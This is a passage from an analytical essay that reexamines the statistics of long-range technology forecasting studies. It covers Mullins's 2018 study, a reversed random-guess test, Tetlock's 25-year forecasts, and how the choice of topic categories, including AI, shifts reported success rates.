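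Mullins's appendix contains a second table of success counts that differs slightly from the one in the main text. It lists 9 successes for expert sourcing instead of 10, 37 for scenarios instead of 40, and 40 for models instead of 41, out of the same totals. The order of the five larger groups stays the same.

### Testing whether the differences could be chance

Mullins used Fisher's exact test to compare the methods in pairs. For a fixed total number of successes in two groups, the test calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly as observed.

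Suppose that three of four trend forecasts succeed, but only one of four expert forecasts does. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight forecasts succeed. The trend group has exactly three successes in 16 of them and all four in one. It would therefore do at least this well by luck 17 times out of 70, a p-value of 0.24, so the result would be unremarkable.

The real comparison has much larger numbers. After the team removed the forecasts with extreme timing errors, quantitative trend analysis had 38 successes out of 78 and expert sourcing had 10 out of 58. If the 48 successes had fallen at random among all 136 forecasts, the trend group would have received about 27.5 of them on average. The probability that it would receive exactly *k* is:

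C(78, *k*) × C(58, 48 − *k*) / C(136, 48)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Adding the probabilities for *k* from 38 to 48 gives a p-value of about 0.0001, so chance is a poor explanation for this difference. The p-value is not the probability that the two methods are equally good, and it doesn't show that the method caused the difference.

Mullins published tests only for the two trend methods. The table adds tests for the three remaining pairs among the five larger groups, calculated in the same way from the same counts. All the tests are one-sided, so they check only whether the first method is better than the second.

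| First method | Second method | Success rates | p-value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | Expert sourcing | 49% and 17% | 0.0001 | Mullins |
| Models | Expert sourcing | 38% and 17% | 0.004 | Recalculation |
| Quantitative trends | Scenarios | 49% and 31% | 0.009 | Mullins |
| Qualitative trends | Expert sourcing | 42% and 17% | 0.009 | Mullins |
| Scenarios | Expert sourcing | 31% and 17% | 0.03 | Recalculation |
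| Quantitative trends | Models | 49% and 38% | 0.10 | Mullins |
| Models | Scenarios | 38% and 31% | 0.16 | Recalculation |
| Qualitative trends | Scenarios | 42% and 31% | 0.17 | Mullins |
| Quantitative trends | Qualitative trends | 49% and 42% | 0.31 | Mullins |
| Qualitative trends | Models | 42% and 38% | 0.43 | Mullins |

Every other method was significantly more accurate than expert sourcing, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Quantitative trend analysis was also significantly more accurate than scenarios, but no other difference was significant. The 2018 study therefore didn't reproduce the earlier finding that quantitative trend analysis beats all other methods. It gives stronger evidence that expert sourcing did badly than that trend analysis did especially well.

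Running many tests makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the 0.05 limit by the number of tests. Mullins discussed the correction for sets of two Fisher tests, where the limit is 0.025, and found that it made no major difference. But comparing every pair of five methods takes ten tests, which lowers the limit to 0.005. Only the advantages of quantitative trends and models over expert sourcing remain significant at that limit. Because forecasts from one document tend to succeed or fail together, even these p-values are probably too low.

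In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser advises against drawing major substantive conclusions from the study, though he thinks other researchers could usefully judge the same forecasts in other ways.

### How far off the dates were

A forecast that missed its window by a year lowers the success rate as much as one whose event never happened. The timing errors show how far off the predicted dates were, but only for events that happened.

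| Method | Events that happened | Mean absolute error (years) | Median absolute error (years) | Mean signed error (years) | Range of signed errors (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 63 | 5.0 | 4.0 | −1.4 | −20 to +14 |
| Quantitative trends | 52 | 5.4 | 4.5 | +0.6 | −14 to +16 |
| Scenarios | 64 | 6.7 | 5.0 | −0.8 | −22 to +19 |
| Qualitative trends | 25 | 7.3 | 5.0 | −0.4 | −21 to +22.5 |
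| Expert sourcing | 19 | 10.1 | 10.0 | −6.3 | −23 to +10 |

Expert sourcing is again the least accurate method, with a typical error of ten years, about twice that of models or quantitative trends. The median error is almost the same as the mean, so one or two very bad forecasts don't explain the result.

Mullins notes that the errors in forecasts from qualitative trend analysis were either less than a year or very large. The mean error of 7.3 years therefore describes a typical forecast poorly.

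Mullins also tested whether the average errors of these five methods differed by more than chance would produce. The report gives the results of a standard test for eight of the ten pairs of methods, and none of those eight differences is significant. The closest to significance is the difference between expert sourcing and quantitative trends, with a p-value of 0.067 after adjustment for the number of comparisons. The two missing pairs are expert sourcing with models and expert sourcing with scenarios. The other results imply that the average error was about 5.2 years larger for expert sourcing than for models, a difference that would probably have been significant. But the data didn't meet the test's assumptions, so Mullins drew no conclusions from the test and devised another one.

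For the replacement test, Mullins calculated an interval around each method's average error, then subtracted the lower and upper limits for quantitative trends from those for each other method. Mullins counted two methods as different if both differences had the same sign. By this test, quantitative trends had smaller errors than expert sourcing, scenarios and qualitative trends, but larger errors than models.

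The result for models shows that the procedure can treat methods as different without good evidence. The interval for models runs from 3.76 to 6.27 years, and the interval for quantitative trends runs from 4.25 to 6.58 years. The intervals mostly overlap, but the methods count as different under the test because both limits are slightly lower for models. A small shift between two intervals is not a good reason to believe that the underlying averages differ.

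In an ordinary comparison of averages, calculated from Mullins's means and variances, only expert sourcing can be distinguished from quantitative trends with reasonable confidence. Its average error was 4.6 years larger than that of quantitative trends, with a margin of error of about 3.4 years either way. The difference was 1.9 years for qualitative trends and 1.3 years for scenarios, but in both cases the margin of error was larger than the difference. For models, the difference was less than half a year.

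The signed error of −6.3 years for expert sourcing means that the predicted events that happened came, on average, about six years earlier than the panel expected. Part of this error comes from one doubtfully coded forecast, about small tactical nuclear bombs. Without that forecast, the average would be −5.3 years.

The average leaves out 39 of the 58 tested forecasts because their events had not happened at all when the team checked, so it does not show that the experts generally expected progress to be too slow. For those 39, the experts expected too much progress. If all 58 forecasts are ordered from the earliest event to the latest, with events that had not happened placed last, the median falls among those that had not happened.

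### Are experts better at "whether" and trends better at "when"?

Fye and colleagues' conclusion from the 2011 study is plausible. New Space Economy's explanation is that specialists know which technical goals are feasible and who is pursuing them, but may know less about the factors that determine timing, such as funding, procurement and adoption. A planner who accepted this would ask experts what to prepare for and use trends to estimate when it will happen.

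The 2018 data are enough to check both parts of the claim. A method's success rate is the share of the events it predicted that happened, multiplied by the share of those that happened within the window.

| Method | Forecasts tested | Event happened at some time | Within the window, of those that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 52 (67%) | 38 (73%) |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 25 (69%) | 15 (60%) |
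| Models | 107 | 63 (59%) | 41 (65%) |
| Scenarios | 128 | 64 (50%) | 40 (63%) |
| Expert sourcing | 58 | 19 (33%) | 10 (53%) |

Quantitative trend forecasts have the best record on timing, as the claim predicts. But expert forecasts came true least often, at half the rate of quantitative trend forecasts (Fisher's test, p of about 0.0001). Including the forecasts that the team removed for extreme timing errors hardly changes this difference. With those included, 22 of 61 expert forecasts came true (36%), compared with 54 of 80 trend forecasts (68%).

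Trend forecasts succeeded more often than expert forecasts mainly because more of the events they predicted happened (67%, against 33% for the experts). Better timing contributed less. If the experts had matched the 67% with their own timing accuracy, their success rate would have risen from 17% to 35%. If they had matched only the trend forecasts' timing accuracy, it would have risen to 24%.

There are several possible reasons why the two studies disagree.

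The 2011 result may depend on what the team counted. The published summary refers to the highest *number* of forecasts that came true. If expert sourcing also supplied the most forecasts, it could have had the most correct ones without the highest success rate. The conclusion about experts makes sense only if their success rate was also high.

The two studies also covered different time horizons. The 2011 study included short-range forecasts, and a specialist who predicts a product two years ahead may already have seen a prototype. The 2018 study included only forecasts of ten years or more, and nearly a quarter of its expert forecasts were for more than 35 years ahead. Experts may be good at recognizing what is nearly ready and much worse at predicting what will eventually be possible. However, by 2018 most of the events that RAND's panel predicted had had decades of extra time to happen.

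RAND probably made the task harder by asking for breakthroughs that are urgently needed, because people will give ambitious answers to that question, and some will be hopes rather than predictions. If experts were asked which existing research projects would lead to a working product, a larger share of their predictions would probably come true. The 2018 result for expert sourcing comes almost entirely from this one panel, while the defense studies drew on many more documents.

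The two methods also predict different kinds of event. Most of the quantitative trend forecasts concern population or agriculture. A growing population will usually reach the predicted level eventually, even if the forecaster misjudged its growth rate. A Mars landing, by contrast, may never take place. Forecasters who mostly predict growing quantities will therefore do well at predicting whether events happen, without any special insight.

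The share of predicted events that happened doesn't fully measure how well a forecaster can tell what will happen from what won't, because a forecaster can raise that share by predicting only safe things. A proper test would also need predictions that events would *not* happen by a certain time, and Mullins reports that the 2018 dataset contains none. The figures show that RAND's experts named many things that never arrived, but not whether forecasters using trends would have done better with the same list.

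## Random guessing and the length of the forecast

RAND's experts were right 17% of the time, which needs to be compared with how often someone picking dates at random would have been right. Mullins put this *random-guess rate* at 21% and reported that all seven methods had beaten it, although expert sourcing and source analysis both had success rates below 21%. Mullins's conclusion about the seven methods comes from a statistical test that was set up the wrong way round. The 21% is also doubtful, because it depends on assumptions that don't fit the forecasts in the study.

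### Where the 21% comes from

In the calculation, a guesser is equally likely to predict an event for any year from 1 to 36 years ahead, and the event is equally likely to happen in any of the 59 years after the forecast. The 59 years are the sum of the longest forecast in the sample, 36 years, and the largest timing error that the team kept in the data, 23 years.

The guess succeeds if the event falls within the success window, which covers the predicted year plus 30% of the forecast length on either side. For a forecast of *t* years, the chance of this is:

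(1 + 2 × 0.3 × *t*) / 59

A ten-year forecast has a seven-year window, so a guess has a 12% chance of success. For a 30-year forecast, the window is 19 years and the chance is 32%. Forecast lengths from 1 to 36 years average 18.5 years, which gives an average window of 12.1 years and a 20.5% chance that a guess succeeds. Mullins reports this as 21%.

But every forecast in the study was for ten years or more. Including lengths of one to nine years, which have narrow windows, understates how often a random guess would be right. Averaging over lengths of 10 to 36 years instead gives a window of 14.8 years and a guess rate of 25%. Weighting by the number of forecasts in each of the study's three length groups also gives about 25%.

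The 59-year span is too long for many of the forecasts. The team finished its work in 2018, so it had only 28 years to look for an event predicted in 1990 for 2000. A seven-year window covers 12% of 59 years but 25% of 28 years.

The formula also does not account for forecasts that gave their own range of years. NASA's forecast that the space program would return more data between 1975 and 2000 than in 1974 had a 26-year window, 44% of the span.

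These problems make the guess rate too low, but the calculation also assumes that every event happens, which makes the rate too high. Only 236 of the 423 events in the tests happened. Someone who put random dates on the same list could have been right only about those 236, which would reduce the 25% to about 14%. For RAND's list, where only a third of the events happened, the rate would be about 8%, or 13% if every forecast had looked 36 years ahead. RAND's 17% would then be better than guessing. However, this comparison does not penalize the panel for predicting so many things that never happened, and choosing what to predict is a large part of forecasting.

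### The reversed test

A hypothesis test measures how surprising the data would be if a particular assumption, called the *null hypothesis*, were true. To show that a method beats guessing, researchers would normally assume that it doesn't and see whether the data are surprising enough to reject that assumption. Mullins instead assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing, so a low p-value would have been evidence that a method was *worse* than guessing. None of the p-values in the main test was low, and Mullins concluded that all seven methods were better than guessing.

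Failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't show that a forecaster beat guessing. Suppose someone makes a single forecast and gets it wrong. A guesser with a 21% success rate would also get it wrong 79% of the time, so the p-value is 0.79 and the test can't reject the null hypothesis. By the same reasoning, this person beat guessing, even though their only forecast was wrong.

Mullins noticed that expert sourcing and source analysis scored below the guess rate, but discounted this because the shortfall was not statistically significant. The result therefore doesn't establish that these methods are worse than guessing, but it is no evidence that they are better.

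An appendix repeats the test with all 435 verified forecasts and reports a p-value of 0.04 for expert sourcing. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so by the study's own test, the experts did worse than guessing, which contradicts its main finding.

The 0.04 depends on both the appendix's count of nine successes instead of ten and the guess rate, though. The appendix gives the guess rate as 21%, but its p-values fit a rate of 25%. For example, source analysis has one success out of eight in both the main text and the appendix, but its p-value is 0.47 in the main text and 0.37 in the appendix. A guess rate of 21% produces 0.47, and 25% produces 0.37. For expert sourcing with nine successes, the p-value is 0.04 at a guess rate of 25% but 0.15 at 21%. With ten successes, it is 0.08 even at 25%.

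The next table shows the test in the correct direction, recalculated from Mullins's main counts. Here a low p-value is evidence that the method beat guessing.

| Method | Successes | Success rate | p-value, guess rate 21% | p-value, guess rate 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple methods | 7 of 7 | 100% | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 78 | 49% | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 36 | 42% | 0.004 | 0.02 |
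| Models | 41 of 107 | 38% | < 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Scenarios | 40 of 128 | 31% | 0.004 | 0.065 |
| Expert sourcing | 10 of 58 | 17% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Source analysis | 1 of 8 | 13% | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Models and both kinds of trend analysis beat guessing, whether guesses are assumed to be right 21% or 25% of the time. Scenarios beat the 21% rate, but the evidence that they beat the more appropriate 25% rate is weaker. There is no evidence that expert sourcing or source analysis beat guessing. The p-value for multiple methods is low, but the test doesn't account for how easy the seven forecasts in that category were.

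### Better baselines than guessing

Muehlhauser did not find the random-guess comparisons in the 2011 and 2018 studies convincing. He thinks such comparisons work when each question has a fixed set of answers. Tetlock, for example, asked in his earlier study of political experts whether a country's borders would stay the same, expand or contract, so a random guess had a one-in-three chance of being right. A prediction that a technology will exist in 2000 has no such set, so researchers have to choose a span of years for the guesser, and the result depends on their choice.

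Even a well-constructed guess rate is easy to beat, because forecasters usually know something about their subject. Muehlhauser suggests comparing their forecasts with a *naive baseline*, a simple method that anyone could have used at the time, such as extending the previous trend in a straight line or polling broadly educated people. NASA's forecast of more data from space would get no credit against the trend baseline, because extending the trend would have given the same prediction.

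For new technologies, a natural baseline is to assume no change. Answering "no" to all 58 expert-sourcing forecasts in the statistical tests would have been right for the 39 events that had not happened when the team checked. The experts had only ten successes, but the comparison is harsh on them because they had no reason to list things they did not expect. Across all 423 forecasts, always answering "no" would have been right only 44% of the time.

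A straight-line baseline would be most useful for judging models and scenarios. It would be less useful for judging quantitative trend analysis, which is often nearly the same as the baseline. That method's 49% success rate may mainly show that simple extrapolation works well for quantities that change slowly. Mullins did not compare the forecasts with such a baseline, which would require finding the figures available when each forecast was made, extending them, and scoring the result with the same success window.

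Tetlock did use naive baselines in his 2005 book on expert political judgment. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, reports that simple rules predicting that the recent past would continue outperformed the experts, and that sophisticated statistical models beat them by much more. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) give a milder summary in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They write that the experts had trouble beating base rates (how often each outcome usually occurs) on changes of leader, policy and economic indicators, but they reject the popular claim that the book showed experts to be no better than chance.

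### Whether shorter forecasts are more accurate

Fye and colleagues found in the 2011 study that shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. According to Mullins, the team's earlier analyses showed that forecasts for more than ten years ahead did worse than short- and medium-term ones. The 2018 study found almost no difference in accuracy between its three length groups, and Mullins concluded that no time frame was more accurate than another.

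This conclusion does not account for the success window, which widens as forecasts get longer. The table compares each group's success rate with the rate expected from guessing, calculated with the formula above on the assumption that forecast lengths are evenly spread within each group.

| Forecast length | Successes | Success rate | Guess rate | Success rate divided by guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
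| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34.0% | 11.9% | 2.9 |
| 11–20 years | 42 of 124 | 33.9% | 17.5% | 1.9 |
| More than 20 years | 94 of 252 | 37.3% | 30.7% | 1.2 |

The ten-year forecasts succeeded almost three times as often as random guesses would have, while the forecasts for more than 20 years did only slightly better than guesses. If the longer forecasts succeeded about as often as the shorter ones despite having wider windows, they were less accurate when measured in years.

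Among events that happened, the average timing error was also smaller for the shortest group of forecasts than for the longest, by 3.3 years. This difference could be due to chance. Mullins gives a p-value of 0.10 after adjusting for the number of comparisons, and the data again did not meet the test's assumptions.

The 2018 study had no forecasts shorter than ten years, so it could not have reproduced the main contrast in the earlier work. Its results are compatible with accuracy falling sharply over the first ten years and more slowly after that, but also with a steady decline hidden by the widening window.

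Measuring errors in years favors short forecasts, because a forecast that something will happen in two years can't be more than two years too late. Allowing a margin of error proportional to the forecast's length favors long ones. A planner who has to order equipment by a certain date needs the error in years. To judge forecasters' relative skill, it is better to compare each group's success rate with a baseline for forecasts of the same length.

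### Tetlock's 25-year forecasts

People often cite Tetlock's 2005 book as evidence that expert predictions become no better than chance after about five years. Muehlhauser looked at the accuracy scores and found a smaller decline than he had assumed when he first heard the claim. Most of the forecasts that Tetlock classed as long-term covered only three to five years. Tetlock had written that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

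The 2023 paper reports on forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, which could not be fully scored until 2022. Participants gave probabilities for events within 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years, Tetlock asked which of 21 candidates, mostly countries, would openly become nuclear powers. In 1997 he also asked 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists in each subject with the other participants.

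They graded the answers with Brier scores, where lower is better, and used two baselines. One always gives a probability of zero, so its score equals the share of cases in which a change occurred. The other always gives the actual frequency of change for that period, which is demanding because nobody could have known this frequency in advance.

| Subject | Length | Cases with a change | Score for "no change" | Score for base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
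|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secession | 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders and secession | 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders and secession | 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

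Nuclear specialists did much better than the baselines even 25 years ahead, with about half the error of the base-rate forecast. On borders, specialists did no better than other forecasters. Both groups had about a third less error than the base-rate forecast at five and ten years, but only about an eighth less at 25.

Scores get worse as forecasts get longer, partly because more changes occur over a longer period, which makes the questions harder. A second measure that helps separate this effect from a loss of skill is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case that changed than to one that didn't. A score of 0.5 is pure guessing and 1 is perfect. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports that nuclear specialists' scores fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while non-specialists' scores fell from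 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' scores fell much more, from 0.86 to 0.75, but were still well above guessing.

On average, nuclear specialists made more accurate forecasts than non-specialists for Pakistan, North Korea and Taiwan. They gave Pakistan a 71% chance over 25 years and North Korea 72%, compared with 51% and 52% from non-specialists. They gave Taiwan 1%, compared with 7%. They were wrong about Iran, giving it 52%, slightly more than the non-specialists did.

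These questions treat time differently from the 2018 study. An event that comes much earlier than expected still counts as happening within 25 years, whereas it would be a failure under Mullins's rules. The probability of an event can therefore only rise as the period gets longer. If an event has probability *f* in each five-year period and the periods are independent, its probability over *n* periods is:

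1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the chance of an event is 10% in every five-year period, it is 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. The participants' answers were closer to this calculation than to simple addition, which would give 20% and 50%. But Tetlock and colleagues found that people who started at 10% or more usually raised their probabilities too little for the longer periods. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years.

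There are good reasons not to expect similar accuracy on other long-range questions. Only three countries on the nuclear list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a chance of success, and they describe the questions as easy and the period as placid. Participants had about a minute per country and answered in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. None of the questions was about when a new technology would appear.

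The results show that accuracy does not decline at the same rate for all forecasts. With each additional year, the average error grew about two and a half times as fast for forecasts about borders as for those about nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues even mention a case, the political scientist Daniel Treisman's research on how economic development affects democratization, in which long-range forecasts proved easier than short-range ones.

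## How topic categories are drawn and why they are disputed

Many technologies are harder to separate into categories than nuclear weapons and national borders, the subjects of Tetlock's 25-year forecasts. A driverless truck is a vehicle, a robot and a computer, and the success or failure of a forecast about one counts towards whichever category a researcher puts it in. Researchers have categorised forecasts differently, so two studies that both report on "computers" may cover different sets of predictions.

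### Who drew the classes and why

In the 2011 study, the Tauri Group recorded a technology area for each forecast to see whether the area affected accuracy. Fye and colleagues name two of the areas in their summary: computers, and autonomous or robotic technologies. The 2018 study includes more area names. Mullins's team kept the heading "technology area" but also used it for subjects that aren't technologies, such as population, labor force and arable land.

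The 2018 study also needed broader classes because it went beyond technology. Mullins lists its six domains without defining them.

Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* takes the 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely, groups them into nine fields, and compares how well the forecasts in each field turned out.

Military planners use topic categories to organize their search for technologies they may need. Ivanova and Gallasch's *Analysis of Emerging Technologies and Trends for ADF Combat Service Support 2016* searches seven domains for technologies that could help supply and support Australian troops. The US Army War College's *Estimation of Technology Convergence by 2035* (2020) starts from eight disciplines and considers where they would combine in ways that matter to the US Army.

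| Scheme | Classes |
|---|---|
| Tauri Group technology areas | Include computers, autonomous and robotic systems, sensors, communications, energy and power, air transportation |
| 2018 study, domains | Technology, economy, demographics, energy, environment, natural resources |
| Albright's fields | Aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, computers and communication, defense, environment, health and humans, infrastructure and transportation, lifestyle, materials |
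| Australian military scan | Health technologies, information and communication technology, materials and manufacturing, power and energy, robotic and autonomous systems, sensors, transportation |
| US Army convergence study | Artificial intelligence, biotechnology, quantum technology, nanotechnology, neurotechnology, autonomous technology, robotics, information technology |

Albright has no field for energy or robotics, so forecasts about either have to go in another field. The Tauri Group puts computers, sensors and aircraft in three separate technology areas, but all three would normally fall under one domain in the 2018 study. Albright and the Australian analysts group computers with communications, while the Tauri Group separates them.

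### Device, science, use or industry

Researchers can sort forecasts by the device they describe, the science behind the device, what people will use it for, or the industry that will make or buy it. Kott and Perconti, for example, describe the military forecasts they checked by type of system, such as guns and missiles.

Sorting forecasts by device is easy when the forecaster names one, but it separates technologies that depend on the same advances. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Technology Areas* (2026) describes materials science as a foundation for robotics, space, energy and synthetic biology. If researchers fail to develop a lighter battery material, forecasts about robots, aircraft and electric cars could all turn out wrong.

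Sorting by use suits planners, who usually start from a need. But one device can have many uses, so a forecast about it can fit several categories. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reproduces a forecast by Kahn and Wiener that lasers and similar devices called masers would have applications including measurement, welding, communication, power transmission and defense. The panel Albright assembled rated it among the four best of the 100 forecasts, so it improved the record of whichever field Albright put it in.

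Most schemes mix these principles. Among Albright's fields, materials concerns what things are made of, defense concerns who uses them, and lifestyle concerns how they affect daily life. A new material can also have a military use, so two careful researchers can agree on what a forecast means and still put it in different classes.

The next table shows where four forecasts might go under each principle. The first is the 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and the others are typical forecasts.

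| Forecast | Device | Science | Use | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-IQ machines | Robots or computers | Artificial intelligence | Automating work | Many |
| A driverless truck | Vehicles | Machine perception and control | Moving freight | Trucking |
| A solar-cell efficiency target | Solar panels | Materials science | Generating electricity | Energy |
| A medical diagnosis program | Computers | Artificial intelligence or medicine | Treating patients | Health care or software |

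The 1964 forecast was that automation would advance from "menial robot services" to high-IQ machines. The robot services suggest robotics, the high IQ suggests computers or AI, and automation also affects the economy. Mullins's team split other sentences into separate predictions. If this one were split too, the menial robots could go under robotics, but the high-IQ machines would still have no obvious class.

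A driverless truck would probably go under infrastructure and transportation in Albright's scheme, and under autonomous and robotic systems in the Tauri Group's. The Australian scheme has both kinds of class, so the truck could go in either. The category also depends on the wording of the forecast. A forecast that driverless trucks will operate on public roads is about technology, but one that they will put half of all truck drivers out of work is about the economy.

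Mullins gives the example of a forecast that solar cells will reach 40% efficiency by 2005. In the 2018 study, this forecast could go under technology or energy. Albright would have had to put it under something like materials or environment.

In Albright's scheme, a medical diagnosis program could go under computers and communication, because it runs on a computer, or under health and humans, because doctors use it to treat patients. The first category includes the forecast of pervasive computer use in business, which the panel rated highly. The second probably includes Kahn and Wiener's two forecasts of human hibernation, which were among the four worst-rated.

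Forecasts on the same topic can also differ in how much progress they predict. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) recommends separating technical feasibility, prototype demonstration, operational deployment, commercial adoption and large-scale economic effects. If most forecasts in one class are about prototypes and most in another are about widespread use, the first class may look more predictable only because its forecasters predicted less progress.

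### Energy or technology in the 2018 data

One possible rule for the 2018 study would classify forecasts about what a device can do as technology, and forecasts about how much energy people produce or use as energy. A forecast of a solar cell's efficiency would count as technology, and a forecast of solar power's share of a country's electricity would count as energy. Mullins doesn't give such a rule, and some forecasts would be hard to classify even with it.

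In 1975, NASA predicted that the American space program would use only laser and microwave beams to transmit large amounts of power between systems in space or between space and Earth. Mullins's team classified this forecast under technology, but it could also have gone under energy because it is about transmitting power. Another forecast, from *Facing the Future*, has the label "energy and power technology", which fits either domain.

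These choices could affect the results. Mullins counts 47 successes among 128 technology forecasts (37%) and 10 among 32 energy forecasts (31%). If three successful forecasts about energy devices moved from technology to energy, energy would have the higher success rate, at 37% compared with 35% for technology. Moving NASA's power forecast, which failed, would instead lower energy's rate to 30% and leave technology's at 37%.

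The energy domain's success rate is easier to change because the domain is small. Moving three successful predictions from technology to energy raises energy's rate by six percentage points and lowers technology's by less than two.

### How a few forecasts can change the ranking

This can happen without anyone changing a verdict on whether a forecast succeeded. Suppose a collection has 14 forecasts that are clearly about computers, eight of them successful, and 14 that are clearly about robotics, seven of them successful. Another six are about driverless vehicles, and only one succeeded.

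| Where the six forecasts go | Computers | Robotics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 9 of 20 (45%) | 7 of 14 (50%) | – |
| Robotics | 8 of 14 (57%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | – |
| Both computers and robotics | 9 of 20 (45%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | – |
| A separate AI class | 8 of 14 (57%) | 7 of 14 (50%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |

Driverless vehicles can be classed as robots or computers, and whichever category includes them looks less accurate. Giving AI its own category makes it look very hard to predict, based on six forecasts. The overall success rate is 16 out of 34 however the forecasts are categorized.

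None of these differences is statistically significant, but a reader who sees only the percentages might conclude that one topic is more predictable than another. Researchers can guard against this by marking the borderline forecasts and recalculating the results with them in each plausible category. If the ranking changes, the data don't support a firm conclusion about which topic is more predictable.

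### One label or several, broad classes or narrow

Mullins's team gave each forecast exactly one domain, so the six domain totals add up to 435. This keeps the arithmetic simple and allows classes to be compared with Fisher's test, which requires groups that do not overlap. But a single label hides the analysts' doubts. A forecast that only just fits under energy looks the same in the data as one about oil production.

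If researchers allow several labels per forecast, they keep this information, but the same forecast can count more than once. In the invented example, the 34 forecasts become 40 entries when the six forecasts about driverless vehicles count as both computers and robots. These shared forecasts also make the two classes look more alike than they are. Researchers could count each shared forecast as half a forecast in each class, but they would need a different statistical test.

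Broad categories contain more forecasts, so chance affects their success rates less, but they can hide large differences between topics. The 2018 study's technology domain, for example, includes forecasts about satellites, weapons and translating machines, and its average success rate may not be close to the rate for any of them.

Narrow categories are more informative but quickly become too small to give precise success rates. Dividing the 128 technology forecasts evenly among nine fields would leave about 14 in each. If five of those 14 succeeded, the field's success rate would be 36%, with a 95% interval from about 16% to 61%. Albright's fields contain only 11 forecasts on average, and changing one verdict in a field of that size would change its success rate by nine percentage points. At the narrow extreme, Luketic's *Future Technology Themes* ranks 100 individual technologies for Australian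 defense planners. The list helps planners decide what to watch, but a test of accuracy would need many forecasts about each technology.

Someone who already knows which forecasts succeeded can, even unintentionally, draw categories that group the successes together. Albright classified Kahn and Wiener's forecasts 35 years after they were made, when many of the outcomes were known. Mullins's team faced less of this risk because it recorded each forecast's domain before checking whether the event had happened.

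Subject also affected which forecasts entered the 2018 study. The team instructed analysts to try to choose forecasts from each document that were diverse in subject or time frame. Analysts who followed this rule would have been more likely to record a document's only forecast about energy than its twentieth about population. The number of forecasts in each domain is therefore a poor guide to what the documents were mostly about.

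### Whether two people would choose the same class

The usual way to test a classification is to have two people sort the same items separately and compare their answers. Mullins reports no such test for the domains. The senior analyst's review of each record would catch obvious mistakes, but a reviewer may accept a label they would not have chosen themselves.

The share of items on which two people agree can be misleading when one category is much larger than another. Suppose two analysts sort 100 forecasts into technology and energy. They both choose technology for 80 and energy for 10, and disagree about the other 10. Their agreement is 90%, but this is mostly because technology is so common.

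*Cohen's kappa*, a standard measure named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each analyst assigned labels at random, using each label as often as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. If the analysts disagree equally in both directions, each of them puts 85 forecasts under technology and 15 under energy. That makes *p*ₑ equal to 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, and kappa about 0.61. At least one analyst chose energy for 20 of the forecasts, and they agreed on only half of those. A success rate for energy would therefore depend heavily on whose labels the researchers used.

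Albright's study has some evidence about agreement on forecasts' accuracy, but not on their subject. The eight panelists independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to "What?" (one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking). The study counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 (a good prediction that had come true) or lower.

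Muehlhauser reports that the panelists differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed most on clearly worded forecasts, such as direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers, and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. Even a forecast that is easy to judge can be hard to classify. The satellite forecast, for example, could go under aerospace or under computers and communication.

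### Where AI belongs

The 2018 study has no AI domain. RAND's forecast of automatic translating machines appears in the data as communications technology, a reasonable choice since the forecast was about improving communication worldwide. But translation is now a standard use of AI, and a researcher who looked for AI forecasts only under computers or robotics would miss this one.

AI can reasonably be classed with computers, because AI programs run on them and faster, cheaper hardware has made many of those programs possible. Albright attributes the success of long-term forecasts about computers and communication to steady trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967. If AI depends on the same trends, it makes sense to put it in the same class. But a forecaster can predict how fast a computer will be without knowing what programmers will get it to do. A computer class may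 consist mostly of forecasts about hardware and ordinary business use, and its success rate would then be a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasts about high-IQ machines.

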